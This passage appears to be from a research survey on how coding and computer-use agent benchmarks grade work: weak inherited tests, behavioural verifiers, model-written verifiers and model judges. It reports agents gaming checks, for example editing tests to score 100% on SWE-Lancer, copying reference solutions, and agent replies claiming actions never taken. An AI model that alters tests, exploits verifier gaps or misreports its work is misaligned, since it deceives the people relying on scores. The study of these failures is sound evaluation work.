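A benchmark can also leave its tests or reference solutions where the agent can access them. An agent that can change the tests can make them accept anything. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could do this on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, and score 100% without completing any job.

When an agent copies the reference solution, the patch works and the pass is correct in that sense, but it does not show that the agent could have written the patch. Stronger tests would not help, since the reference solution passes those too. In 60 trials on SWE-Bench Pro, Liu and colleagues found that shortcuts of this general kind raised one model's score from 50% to 65%. Benchmark builders can prevent many of them by removing the project's later history from the agent's environment and blocking its network access.

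### How many passing patches are wrong

*UTBoost* was an early attempt to find gaps in SWE-bench's tests automatically. A language model reads the issue and the code, chooses where new tests should go and writes them. The program then runs these tests on the merged fix and on every agent patch that passed the original tests. Where the results differ, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

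Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 26 (5.2%) had inadequate tests, though all 26 had passed the human screening of 2024. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, and 92 of these patches (15.7%) failed the new tests.

The researchers also corrected the program that reads test results from the log, which misread test names when an entry ran over two lines. This correction changed the lists of required tests for 271 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. With the new tests and the corrected program together, 169 passes became failures and 11 of 45 leaderboard positions changed, so the new tests account for only part of the changes in ranking.

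The 5.2% is a minimum that depends on how hard the researchers searched. Yu and colleagues, who found 251 tasks with weak tests, used a newer model and a more aggressive method. Their program writes incorrect patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests to reject them. When they applied *UTBoost* to the same 11,041 passing patches, it rejected 105 of them on 10 tasks, while their own tests rejected 2,184.

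Running more of the code is not enough to catch wrong patches, because a test can run a faulty line without checking the value it produces. In the same study, a first round of generated tests exposed wrong patches on 190 tasks. Extra tests for lines that had not yet run raised this only to 198, and tests aimed at specific wrong patches raised it to 251.

Harder tasks do not have better tests. The stronger tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points on 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-Bench Verified.

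Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks whose new tests they had to correct (53 of 500). *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this differs from the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Yu and colleagues inspected 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handle the main case but miss others.

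*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* is more cautious about calling a patch wrong. Its program, PatchDiff, writes tests that one patch passes and the other fails when it compares an agent's patch with the merged fix. It found such a difference for 29.6% of the 877 passing patches. The researchers then inspected 77 of these patches by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 |
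| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide | 51 |

Half of the 22 incorrect patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. The undecided patches mostly differ from the merged fix in details that the issue leaves open. For example, in a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure to a file raises an error. The undecided patch and the merged fix both remove the error, but only the merged fix restores the reloaded figure's link to the drawing surface, which the issue neither requires nor rules out.

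From this sample, the researchers estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are incorrect, which inflates scores by 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in their abstract). The estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable, and if all of those were incorrect, the share would be about 31%. Most of that uncertainty comes from vague issue descriptions, so inspecting more patches would not remove it.

### The audit of training tasks

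Developers also train coding agents on tasks with inherited tests and use the test result as the reward. A false pass then rewards the model for work that does not solve the problem.

Liu and colleagues collected 21,099 such tasks from three public datasets, of which 17,861 passed the usual fail-to-pass check. For each of these, an agent tried to write a plausible patch that did not fix the issue, and ran the tests on it. A wrong patch earned the full reward on 5,351 of these tasks (30%).

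Snowflake gives an example from the hardware-design library Amaranth. The issue is a request to rename the class `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, as Python had done. The tests check only that a program can import something called `EnumType`. A one-line change that adds the new name as an alias passes all 20 tests, although the class keeps its old name.

The audit counted tasks for which at least one wrong patch passes. The share of passing patches that are wrong could be much lower, because it depends on how often agents write such patches. According to Snowflake, the agent had access to the merged fix and the tests, which would have helped it find gaps, although Liu and colleagues describe the wrong patches as written from the issue alone. The audit also relied on a language model to decide which patches were wrong.

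A training experiment gives some independent support. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,889 of the 5,351 tasks, then trained a small model once with the old tests and once with the new. The model trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the old tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps.

On the training tasks, by contrast, the model scored higher under the old tests. After 250 steps, it had passed on every attempt in a group for 40.9% of the tasks under the old tests and 29.0% under the new ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to false passes. If the new tests had mainly rejected correct patches, training with them would probably not have improved the model more on other tasks. However, most of their comparisons rest on a single training run, and SWE-bench Verified also has weak tests.

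### What maintainers would merge

The studies discussed so far assess patches by what they do. In a March 2026 study, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead asked whether the software's maintainers would merge the patches.

METR used patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and included GPT-5. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 of the patches on GitHub. METR asked them to apply their normal standards but to overlook missing tests. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason.

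The maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 original human fixes, and METR uses this rate as its baseline. It divides each model's merge rate by the baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test-based score, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with a gap of 34.9 points before adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

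The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human fixes, the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted gap could be from roughly 18 to 30 points. The baseline may also be too high, since the maintainers could have recognized fixes that their projects had already merged.

Patches that the maintainers rejected only for code quality are not false passes if the standard is whether the software works. METR charts each model's reasons for rejection but does not give their shares in the text, so the 24.2 points cannot be divided exactly by reason. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

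The estimates for SWE-bench Verified rise as the scrutiny becomes stricter.

| Study | How it rechecked passing patches | Passing patches rejected | Average fall in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost*, as rerun by Yu and colleagues | added tests | 1% | 0.7 |
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | all existing tests | 7.8% | 4.5 |
| The same study | existing tests, PatchDiff and inspection | 11.0% (estimate) | 6.4 |
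| Yu and colleagues | tests aimed at wrong patches | 19.8% | 14.6 |
| METR | maintainer review, adjusted | about half | 24.2 |

The studies cover different agents, so the differences between rows are only approximate. The last row also includes rejections for code quality, so it is not a rate of broken patches.

METR qualifies the claim in several ways. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better prompting might remove many of the faults, so METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The study covers part of one benchmark and a single agent setup, and the maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally have. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. METR also found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this evidence weak because it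 depends on which models are included.

### One wrongly rejected task in 27

METR assumes in its calculation that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches from 27 tasks. They found valid patches for only one task (3.7%). OpenAI, by contrast, found material defects in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, mostly tests that reject correct work.

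Much of the difference comes from how the tasks and patches were chosen. OpenAI audited tasks that its model o3 kept failing, and unfair tests are concentrated in such tasks. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and METR notes that it did not choose them at random. The patches also came from only three projects, which did not include Django or SymPy, where several of the unfair tests described earlier came from.

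The standards also differ. OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject some valid solution, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge a particular patch. Even when a task's tests are unfair, a patch that fails them may be wrong. If the patch works but is badly written, failing it is unfair by OpenAI's standard but not by METR's. The maintainers turned down 32% of the human fixes, so they would probably also have turned down some working patches that the tests had wrongly failed.

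Finally, the sample of 27 tasks is very small. Even if it had been random, the 95% interval around one in 27 would run from about 0.1% to 19%. OpenAI's defective tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, which is within that range, although the two percentages measure slightly different things.

METR corrected its results using its estimate that maintainers would have merged 3.7% of the attempts that failed the tests, and found little change. A rate near the top of the estimate's interval would change the results more. About 44% of the attempts in the study failed the tests, so if maintainers would have merged 19% of those, the adjusted merge rate would rise by about 12 points, half of METR's gap.

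## Checks written for the benchmark and the errors they still make

Contributors do not write their tests to grade other people's solutions, so some benchmark builders write new checks. A behavioural verifier uses the finished software through its public interfaces and examines the output. It should test exactly what the prompt asks for and accept every reasonable implementation.

These demands conflict when the prompt is short. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026) gives the example of a made-up function, `runHook`, which must run a callback (a piece of code that the user supplies) whether the callback finishes at once or after a delay. One test supplies an immediate callback and checks that it ran. Another supplies a callback that waits ten milliseconds and checks that `runHook` does not finish first. An agent can pass both tests however it organises the code behind `runHook`.

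Even these tests import `runHook` from a file called `hooks.js`, so a correct solution that uses other names will fail unless the prompt or the existing code specifies those names. Neither test covers a callback that raises an error. If the prompt doesn't specify whether `runHook` should pass the error on or suppress it, a test for either behaviour would reject some reasonable solutions, but leaving the case untested would let careless ones pass. The builder can specify the behaviour in the prompt, but then the agent no longer has to make that decision.

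### How DeepSWE builds its checks

DeepSWE is the best-documented attempt to meet both demands for coding agents. Datacurve, a company that produces training data for coding models, released it in May 2026. It has 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories and five programming languages. Engineers write the tasks from scratch, and many of them are maintainers or core contributors of the projects they write for. As Epoch AI notes, the solutions are never contributed back to the projects, so an agent has no merged fix to memorize or copy.

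The prompts average 2,158 characters, about half the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the reference solutions average 668 lines. The verifiers test the requested behaviour through public interfaces and include regression tests for existing behaviour. Datacurve ran the tests three times to find unstable ones and reviewed trial rollouts.

Shi, an engineer at Datacurve, acknowledges that some of the short prompts hint at a method so that agents can make meaningful progress, and suggests that adding a model judge might allow looser prompts. Shi also reports fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but the published figures behind this comparison (1.4% against 32%) measure how often the verifiers disagree with a model judge, not how often they are wrong.

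Datacurve revised the benchmark in June. The agent now commits its changes, and the benchmark's software applies them as a patch in a fresh container before running the tests, so an agent can no longer pass by tampering with the test software in its own workspace. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the verifier now also reports every test by name, which exposes an agent that drops tests or makes them exit early. The company removed later commits from the agent's copy of each repository, corrected "dependency drift" (changes in the outside software a task relies on) and deleted unstable tests from some tasks.

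Ten model configurations ran on both versions. Eight scores changed by less than four points, but GPT-5.5 at medium effort rose from 48% to 54% and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 28% to 37%. These changes reflect both the repairs and ordinary variation between runs, so they don't show how many verdicts the old verifiers got wrong.

### Four reference solutions that failed their own tests

Within days of the first release, June Kim did a basic outside check, applying each of the 113 reference solutions and running its verifier (*Auditing DeepSWE*, 2026). This needs no model, and checking all 113 took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

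In the first run, all 113 tasks failed. Kim suspected a shared fault, since 113 separate defects would be unlikely, and found it in the audit's setup. Kim's machine lacked Docker Compose, an extension the grading framework uses to start its containers, so every task stopped before it reached the verifier.

After Kim installed the extension, 109 solutions passed and four failed. The four were for tasks from the LangChain, Narwhals, Prometheus and skrub projects, and they failed again when Kim ran each one alone. Kim lists a broken task, an unstable test and a change in the environment as possible causes, and leaves the diagnosis to the maintainers.

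Even if these four verifiers reject every correct solution, the effect on scores is small, because the highest possible score is still 96.5%. The best model on the revised version scored 70%. A reference solution may also be wrong, in which case its verifier is right to reject it.

Datacurve does not appear to have answered Kim directly. The fixes in version 1.1 correspond to two of Kim's three possible causes, but it isn't clear whether they involved these four tasks. In a later audit of DeepSWE, Zhang and colleagues also found four reference solutions that did not get full marks, and three more whose verdicts changed between runs. They treated all seven as problems with their own environment and excluded them. They do not name the tasks, so their four may not be the same as Kim's.

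### Incomplete work that passes

Zhang and colleagues tested what DeepSWE's verifiers accept besides the reference solutions by deleting one block of changes at a time from the reference patches and grading what was left. On 36 of the 106 remaining tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches received full marks.

Zhang and colleagues still call DeepSWE's verifiers the strongest official ones they examined. The count of 36 tasks is not a false pass rate, and some of the deleted blocks may have been unnecessary. When the team deleted single lines instead, the verifiers still gave full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the line was only a comment or documentation.

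They found more serious faults in Agents' Last Exam, which has a separate evaluation program for each task. They confirmed that the program accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one on 27 of the 82 tasks they audited. One program grades the transfer of transaction records by comparing five totals. It never checks which customer a transaction belongs to, so a solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. Another grades a survival analysis partly by searching the agent's script for five text patterns, without running it, and it accepted a solution whose survival times were random numbers.

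One model reported possible defects in the evaluation programs, and a second model tried to refute the reports. Of the 158 reports that survived, 91 described a program that was too lenient and 29 described one that was too strict.

### Checks that agree with their own answers

Most of the verifier defects recorded in another benchmark, ReviveBench, were false fails. The benchmark has ten tasks in which agents restore scientific software that no longer runs, and thirteen in which they build an engineering or business program, such as a circuit simulator, from a written specification. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) report 28 verifier defects that they recorded while building and auditing the benchmark. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the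 model.

The team calibrated its verifiers by running a reference implementation through them, much as Kim did with DeepSWE. This check is weak when the same implementation also produced the expected answers, because the verifier compares the program's output with itself. One reference program recorded events a cycle later than the specification's worked example required, and it passed calibration every time. The team noticed only when three models produced identical logs, one cycle earlier than the reference. Working out a few expected answers by hand would have exposed the mistake.

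Similarly, a verifier may set a numerical tolerance that the method prescribed in the specification cannot meet. Running the reference program will not reveal this if the program shares assumptions with the grading formulas. Liu, Dai and colleagues therefore added what they call an achievability probe, in which they solved every case strictly as specified and measured the resulting error. When they first used the probe, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods did not meet, and they deleted one case.

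The grading may also be wrong when independent solutions agree on an answer that differs from the reference. In one task, three models calculated the same foreign-currency amounts, all different from the reference, which had applied a scale factor that the specification never defined. But models can also share a mistake, or the fault can lie elsewhere in the grading. Four solutions to another task agreed on the area of a shape, but the reference value was right. Before measuring the area, the program that produced the reference had repaired a polygon whose edges crossed, but the grading program had not.

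The two false passes had simpler causes. In the first, some criteria required success on only 90% of cases, so a circuit design tool could pass with 12 correct designs out of 13, even though the verifier had proved the thirteenth wrong. In the second, the task was to build a fluid-dynamics solver, but a 134-line program that solved nothing could pass by evaluating formulas printed in the specification and reporting a hard-coded zero for a measure of numerical error. The verifier accepted that zero instead of calculating the error from the program's output. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but the task did not require one, so the team withdrew its earlier claim that passing showed the ability to build one.

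A large majority of the defects in this log are false fails, which may partly reflect how the team found them. The builders have a reason to investigate when a strong model fails or several models disagree with the reference in the same way, but not when a wrong solution passes. Zhang and colleagues wrote both near-misses that should fail and unusual solutions that should pass, so their finding that lenient faults are more common in official verifiers is less exposed to this bias.

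### When the maintainers' tests are better

In security benchmarks, a check can follow the prompt closely and still accept bad work. Many of these benchmarks give the agent a crash report, then test its patch by running a proof of concept, an input known to cause the crash. If the program no longer crashes, the patch passes. The check doesn't depend on specific names or internal structure, so it will rarely reject a correct patch. Strong models now pass it almost every time. According to *PatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, a set of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, under SEC-bench's original validation.

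In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) compared this kind of check with tests written by the software's maintainers. They collected 112 security-relevant bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust, and kept only bugs whose original fix came with new or changed tests. Each patch had to build, survive ten runs of the proof of concept, pass the project's existing tests and then pass the tests from the original fix.

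| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the maintainers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

The projects' existing tests caught little of this, since 94.6% of Opus 4.7's patches passed them.

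The new tests can catch faulty patches that older tests miss, as happened with a bug in the programming language PHP. The function `range()` produces a list of values between two endpoints, and the call `range(9.9, [])` made PHP crash because the code treated a value that was not text as text. The maintainers corrected the faulty condition. A more defensive patch raises an error whenever either endpoint is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the defensive patch also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. The maintainers' new test includes this call, so the defensive patch fails it.

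The inherited test is fair here, even though it enforces something the crash report leaves out, which earlier counted as a fault. PHP's intended behaviour exists independently of the fix, and a careful engineer would try to preserve it. The maintainers knew which similar inputs a hasty fix was likely to break.

An experiment on the 62 Go bugs also suggests that agents can pass the crash check more often without their fixes improving as much. When Le and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.0 the source code of the proof of concept, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

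The results don't show that a third of Opus 4.7's crash-stopping patches are wrong, because the maintainers' tests come from the original fixes, as in SWE-bench, and can enforce arbitrary details in the same way. The study also compares those tests with a very limited check written for the benchmark. A benchmark builder who knew PHP well could have written a behavioural verifier that includes `range(9.9, '0')`. The results therefore support using the maintainers' knowledge of the software, which Datacurve also tries to do by recruiting maintainers to write its tasks.

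Adding the maintainers' tests also caused some correct work to be marked as failed. In the web framework Fiber, an agent fixed a bug correctly and updated an existing test to cover it. The maintainers had changed the same test, so the grading program could not apply their version and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one complete run. Le and colleagues now restore the affected files before they add the tests.

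Another fault was in the researchers' setup rather than the tests. The agent program Claude Code calls a second model before it runs a command. The setup could not reach that model, so each command waited about two minutes, and long tasks could run out of time. DeepSWE, like many benchmarks, counts a timeout as a failure, so a fault of this kind would look like a lack of ability.

### Verifiers written by models

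Writing good checks by hand is slow, and having a model write them is an obvious way to save time. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested 19 models on 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks. Each model wrote one verifier per task from the prompt and the environment, without a reference solution. The researchers then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions whose correctness they had already established. These included unusual correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

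Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting incorrect solutions than at accepting correct ones. Depending on the model, they accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of incorrect ones. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers had the best overall result, with rates of 67.4% and 94.6%. If they performed equally well on real attempts, an agent that solved half of its tasks would score about 36%.

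In a closer analysis of nine models, verifiers that rejected every solution to their task produced 88% to 96% of the false fails. In separate runs of GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the verifiers were of this kind, and the others rarely rejected correct work. Testing a verifier on a single correct solution would reveal that it rejects everything, but the only solutions the models could try were their own.

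Yin and colleagues read some of these verifiers to find out what had gone wrong. For a banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query about a customer's past disputes. The verifier rejected all nine correct solutions because each included that query. In a retail task, the verifier had to recognize three office items, but its keyword list did not include headphones.

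The models had often tested their verifiers, but the tests did not expose these faults. Some models tried only solutions that fitted their own mistaken assumptions, and others submitted a verifier without ever seeing it accept a complete correct solution. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort barely changed the overall result.

Better instructions help somewhat. Zhang and colleagues' system, Veritas, gives a coding agent a description of the evidence the verifier will receive, any applicable rules about the subject, and nine principles for writing checks, such as judging outcomes and ignoring details that the task does not fix. On all four benchmarks where verifiers were compared by running solutions, those written with Veritas matched the official verdicts more often than those from seven ordinary agent programs using the same underlying model.

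The principles mattered most on τ²-bench. Without them, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work, so agreement fell from 0.79 to 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with all its instructions, Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. It rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of solutions that the researchers had cut short or damaged. The two studies share several researchers, so they are not fully independent. Both also rely mainly on constructed solutions, which may be easier or harder to grade than real attempts.

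One Veritas verifier shows how to check a program well when no reference solution is available. The task is to write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, but the environment supplies signals only from an undamaged plate. A verifier written by an ordinary agent checked only that the program returned a point on the plate, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre. The Veritas verifier altered the signals to imitate damage at three chosen points, so it could check the program's output against known locations.

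Human-written verifiers are also an imperfect standard for these comparisons. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and discarded 45 because of defects in the original benchmarks. They discarded all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

Models can therefore reduce the effort of drafting a check more easily than the effort of making sure that it works. Running existing reference solutions takes little effort, as Kim's audit showed, and finds verifiers that reject everything. Finding narrower faults requires a second correct solution that does not share the author's assumptions, as well as wrong solutions that almost succeed. Someone also has to decide whether each solution meets the prompt. SWE-Bench Pro V2 needed a second engineer to do this for every edited prompt. That work may help explain why DeepSWE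 has only 113 tasks, while some datasets with inherited tests have tens of thousands.

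## How model judges err when they grade agents

A model judge takes much less work to set up than a behavioural verifier because it does not need a separate program for every task. Its mistakes depend largely on the evidence it receives and the question it has to answer.

### What a judge can see

| Evidence the judge receives | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request and final reply | whether the reply answers the request | mistakes that the reply does not mention |
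| Screenshots | what appeared on the screen | hidden formulas, saved files, text that has scrolled away |
| Record of all actions and tool outputs | skipped or wrongly ordered steps | properties of the finished files that no single action records |
| The final environment, with tools to inspect it | files, formulas, database contents | earlier events that left no trace |

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* gives an example of an error that a judge would miss if it read only the agent's reply. The agent had to report how well an image-captioning model performs. It claimed an improvement of 6.2% on a standard measure, which sounds plausible, but the screenshot of the page it had opened shows 2.8%.

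Agent systems often shorten the record of a run before a judge reads it. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) had seven models judge the same runs from full and shortened records. When the shortened record merged several operations into one, or gave only the result of a sub-agent's work, the judges lost about 31% of the verdicts they had got right from the full record. When it left out the detail of earlier steps, they lost 20%. In some of these cases the judge gave a wrong verdict, and in others it reached none. Restoring the missing evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

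### State that is not on the screen

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares a model judge with programmed verifiers on desktop work. People labeled one completed rollout for each of 120 tasks sampled from the paper's benchmark. The verifiers' grades matched the human labels on 113 rollouts (94%), and the judge's grades matched them on 95 (79%). These figures measure agreement, so they don't separate false passes from false fails.

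The judge and the verifiers used the same checklists. The judge read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, chose the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined the screenshots from those steps. It could also ask for more. On individual checklist items, the judge agreed with the people 92.2% of the time, and the verifiers did so 97.3% of the time. The gap is wider for whole tasks because a task has about seven items on average, and one wrong item can change the verdict.

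In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells, but typed both words into one. On a screenshot the two results look almost the same, especially if the grid lines are faint. A verifier reads the workbook itself and checks the value in each cell. The same kind of problem occurs in terminal tasks, where the line that reports an error may have scrolled out of view.

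The comparison favours the verifiers in two ways. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks whose criteria a program could not check reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram appears to connect two particular boxes. They had also used a model judge to find and repair faults in the verifiers. Before the repairs, the verifiers agreed with the people on only 85.2% of the same 120 tasks, about six percentage points more than the judge.

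One of the repaired verifiers was for the photo program darktable. An agent had correctly tagged three images, but the verifier checked the wrong database file for the tags and marked four of the ten criteria as failed. The judge passed all ten. Datacurve also uses a model judge to look for errors in its verifiers. Wei and colleagues' verifiers and judge disagreed about at least one criterion in 159 of 450 simple tasks, and the researchers attributed 76 of these cases to the verifier.

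### Judging the outcome and judging the steps

A model judge can grade the outcome, by deciding whether the agent achieved the user's goal, or the steps, by deciding whether the agent acted properly along the way. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), for example, the judge identifies the subgoal each step serves and decides whether that subgoal is feasible and whether the step makes progress towards it.

Judging an agent's process can give a different verdict from judging its outcome. An agent that refunds the right amount without checking that the customer is eligible achieves the outcome but skips a required step. An agent that finds the right product and then cannot get past a login page has worked well, but the user still has no product. A success rate normally measures outcomes, so a judge that gives credit for good effort will inflate it.

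*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how much a judge can detect from the outcome alone, using a simulated customer-support desk with a written procedure. A script produced 100 correct runs, and Mohammadi made 300 faulty ones, each by inserting a single fault into a correct run. The faults were of six types, with 50 runs of each. Because the faults were inserted deliberately, the labels did not depend on human annotators.

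The same 14-billion-parameter model judged all 400 runs twice, once reading only the request and the final reply, and once reading every step with instructions to check each one.

| Runs | Failed by the reply-only judge | Failed by the step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (100) | 33 | 0 |
| Four fault types that leave the reply unchanged (200) | 109 | 200 |
| Agent stops too early (50) | 50 | 48 |
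| Reply contains an invented promise (50) | 25 | 9 |

The reply-only judge can't detect any of the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged, because it is given the same evidence for those runs as for the correct runs they came from. It still failed 109 of the faulty runs, because it tended to reject certain kinds of reply whether or not the run was faulty. For example, it failed 13 of the 17 correct runs that ended in a full-price refund. Mohammadi therefore recommends comparing each faulty run with its correct original and reporting the difference between the two failure rates. For these 200 runs the difference is zero, and it would be zero on average for any judge limited to the request and the reply.

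The step-checking judge often missed false statements in the agent's reply. One faulty reply ended with the sentence "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the agent had cancelled nothing. The judge went through all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It caught one of the four invented promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A majority vote over three verdicts did not help, because the verdicts were mostly wrong on the same runs.

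The judge's instructions also affect its grades. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it still caught many of the hidden faults, but the difference in failure rates fell from 100 to 69 percentage points.

The step-checking judge did much worse on real runs. Mohammadi had the same model act as the support agent in 60 episodes, and a rule-based checker found 13 of them faulty. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, and 4 of the other 47. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the other 47. All 13 faulty runs had stopped too early, often in ways that the inserted faults did not include. The sample is small and the checker misses two types of fault, but the step-checking judge is clearly less reliable at catching an agent's own mistakes than its perfect score on 200 inserted faults would suggest.

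Larger judges can also accept a description of work as proof that the agent did it. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second model reviewed suspicious passing scores and found 143 that the evidence did not support. In some, the agent was stuck in a loop, and in others it had written text that only resembled a tool call.

### A judge designed to avoid false passes

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes a judge for web tasks that its developers at Microsoft and Browserbase call the Universal Verifier, although language models reach its verdicts. It grades a rollout as follows:

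1. A model writes a list of separate criteria from the task alone, without seeing the rollout.
2. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant few per criterion.
3. It scores the criteria from the record of actions, then again with the screenshots, to expose claims that the screenshots contradict.
4. It looks for side effects that the user did not request, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
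5. It gives a score for the process and a separate pass or fail for the outcome.

A typical rollout with 47 screenshots needed 65 model calls.

Much of the judge's improvement during development came from better criteria. In one task, the agent had to find a concert on one website and songs by its performers on another. An earlier version of the judge required ticket prices and links, which the user had not requested, and so marked a successful run as a failure. The developers found that a model that writes and scores the criteria in a single call tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did.

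The judge was compared with two older ones, the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge, on two sets of human-labelled rollouts. The rates below are for outcome verdicts.

| Judge and model | False passes, 140 internal rollouts | False fails, internal | False passes, 106 external rollouts | False fails, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
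| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier almost never passes a failed run, but it rejects nearly a third of successful ones. If an agent really succeeded on 40% of its tasks, the verifier would score it at about 28%, based on the internal error rates. WebVoyager's original judge would score the same agent at about 57%. Moving the older judges to a stronger model mostly made them stricter, with fewer false passes and more false fails.

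The 1% is probably optimistic, because the developers used the internal rollouts to tune the judge over 32 experiments. Both sets of rollouts also came from one small agent, Fara-7B, and another agent's mistakes might be harder to catch.

### Judging long rubrics

Some benchmarks give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared four judges on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks, in which agents produce spreadsheets, presentations and other documents. They also used 396 criteria from 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar. The table gives the percentage of criteria on which each judge differed from the human labels, with separate figures for three of the nine types of banking criterion.

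| Judge | Evidence | All banking | Single figures | Visual style | Values traced across files | All assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | files and tools in the agent's environment | 9.2 | 4.8 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 5.3 |
| Archipelago | extracted content of changed files | 10.3 | 5.3 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 21.8 |
| AutoRubric | record of actions, no direct access to files | 11.1 | 5.9 | 17.0 | 14.1 | 7.6 |
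| Agent-as-a-Judge | files, opened in a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 19.8 |

All four judges were better at confirming a single figure than at tracing a value through several files or assessing how a slide looked. Even with access to the files, Gandalf was slightly worse at tracing than AutoRubric, which had only the record of actions.

The best evidence for grading also depends on the task. Archipelago nearly matched Gandalf on banking documents, but made about four times as many errors on the assistant tasks. Many criteria for the assistant tasks concern whether the agent sent a message or created an event. AutoRubric can find this in the record of tool calls, but a snapshot of files may not show it.

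Gandalf's small lead on banking work is weak evidence that it is the better judge, because Dücker and colleagues developed it themselves and the study has only one rollout per task. Even a 9.2% error rate means about nine wrong verdicts per banking task, because each rubric has about 100 criteria. If a task passed only when every criterion was met, one such error could make correct work fail.

The judge's model family can also affect its verdicts. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare coding runs by agents based on the same two models. The judges chose different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of the comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in the other 5%, each preferred the agent from the other family. The effect was largest for how pleasant the agent was to work with and smaller for the quality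 of the result. The judges compared pairs of runs, so the bias in pass-or-fail verdicts may differ.

### Narrow questions and exact checks

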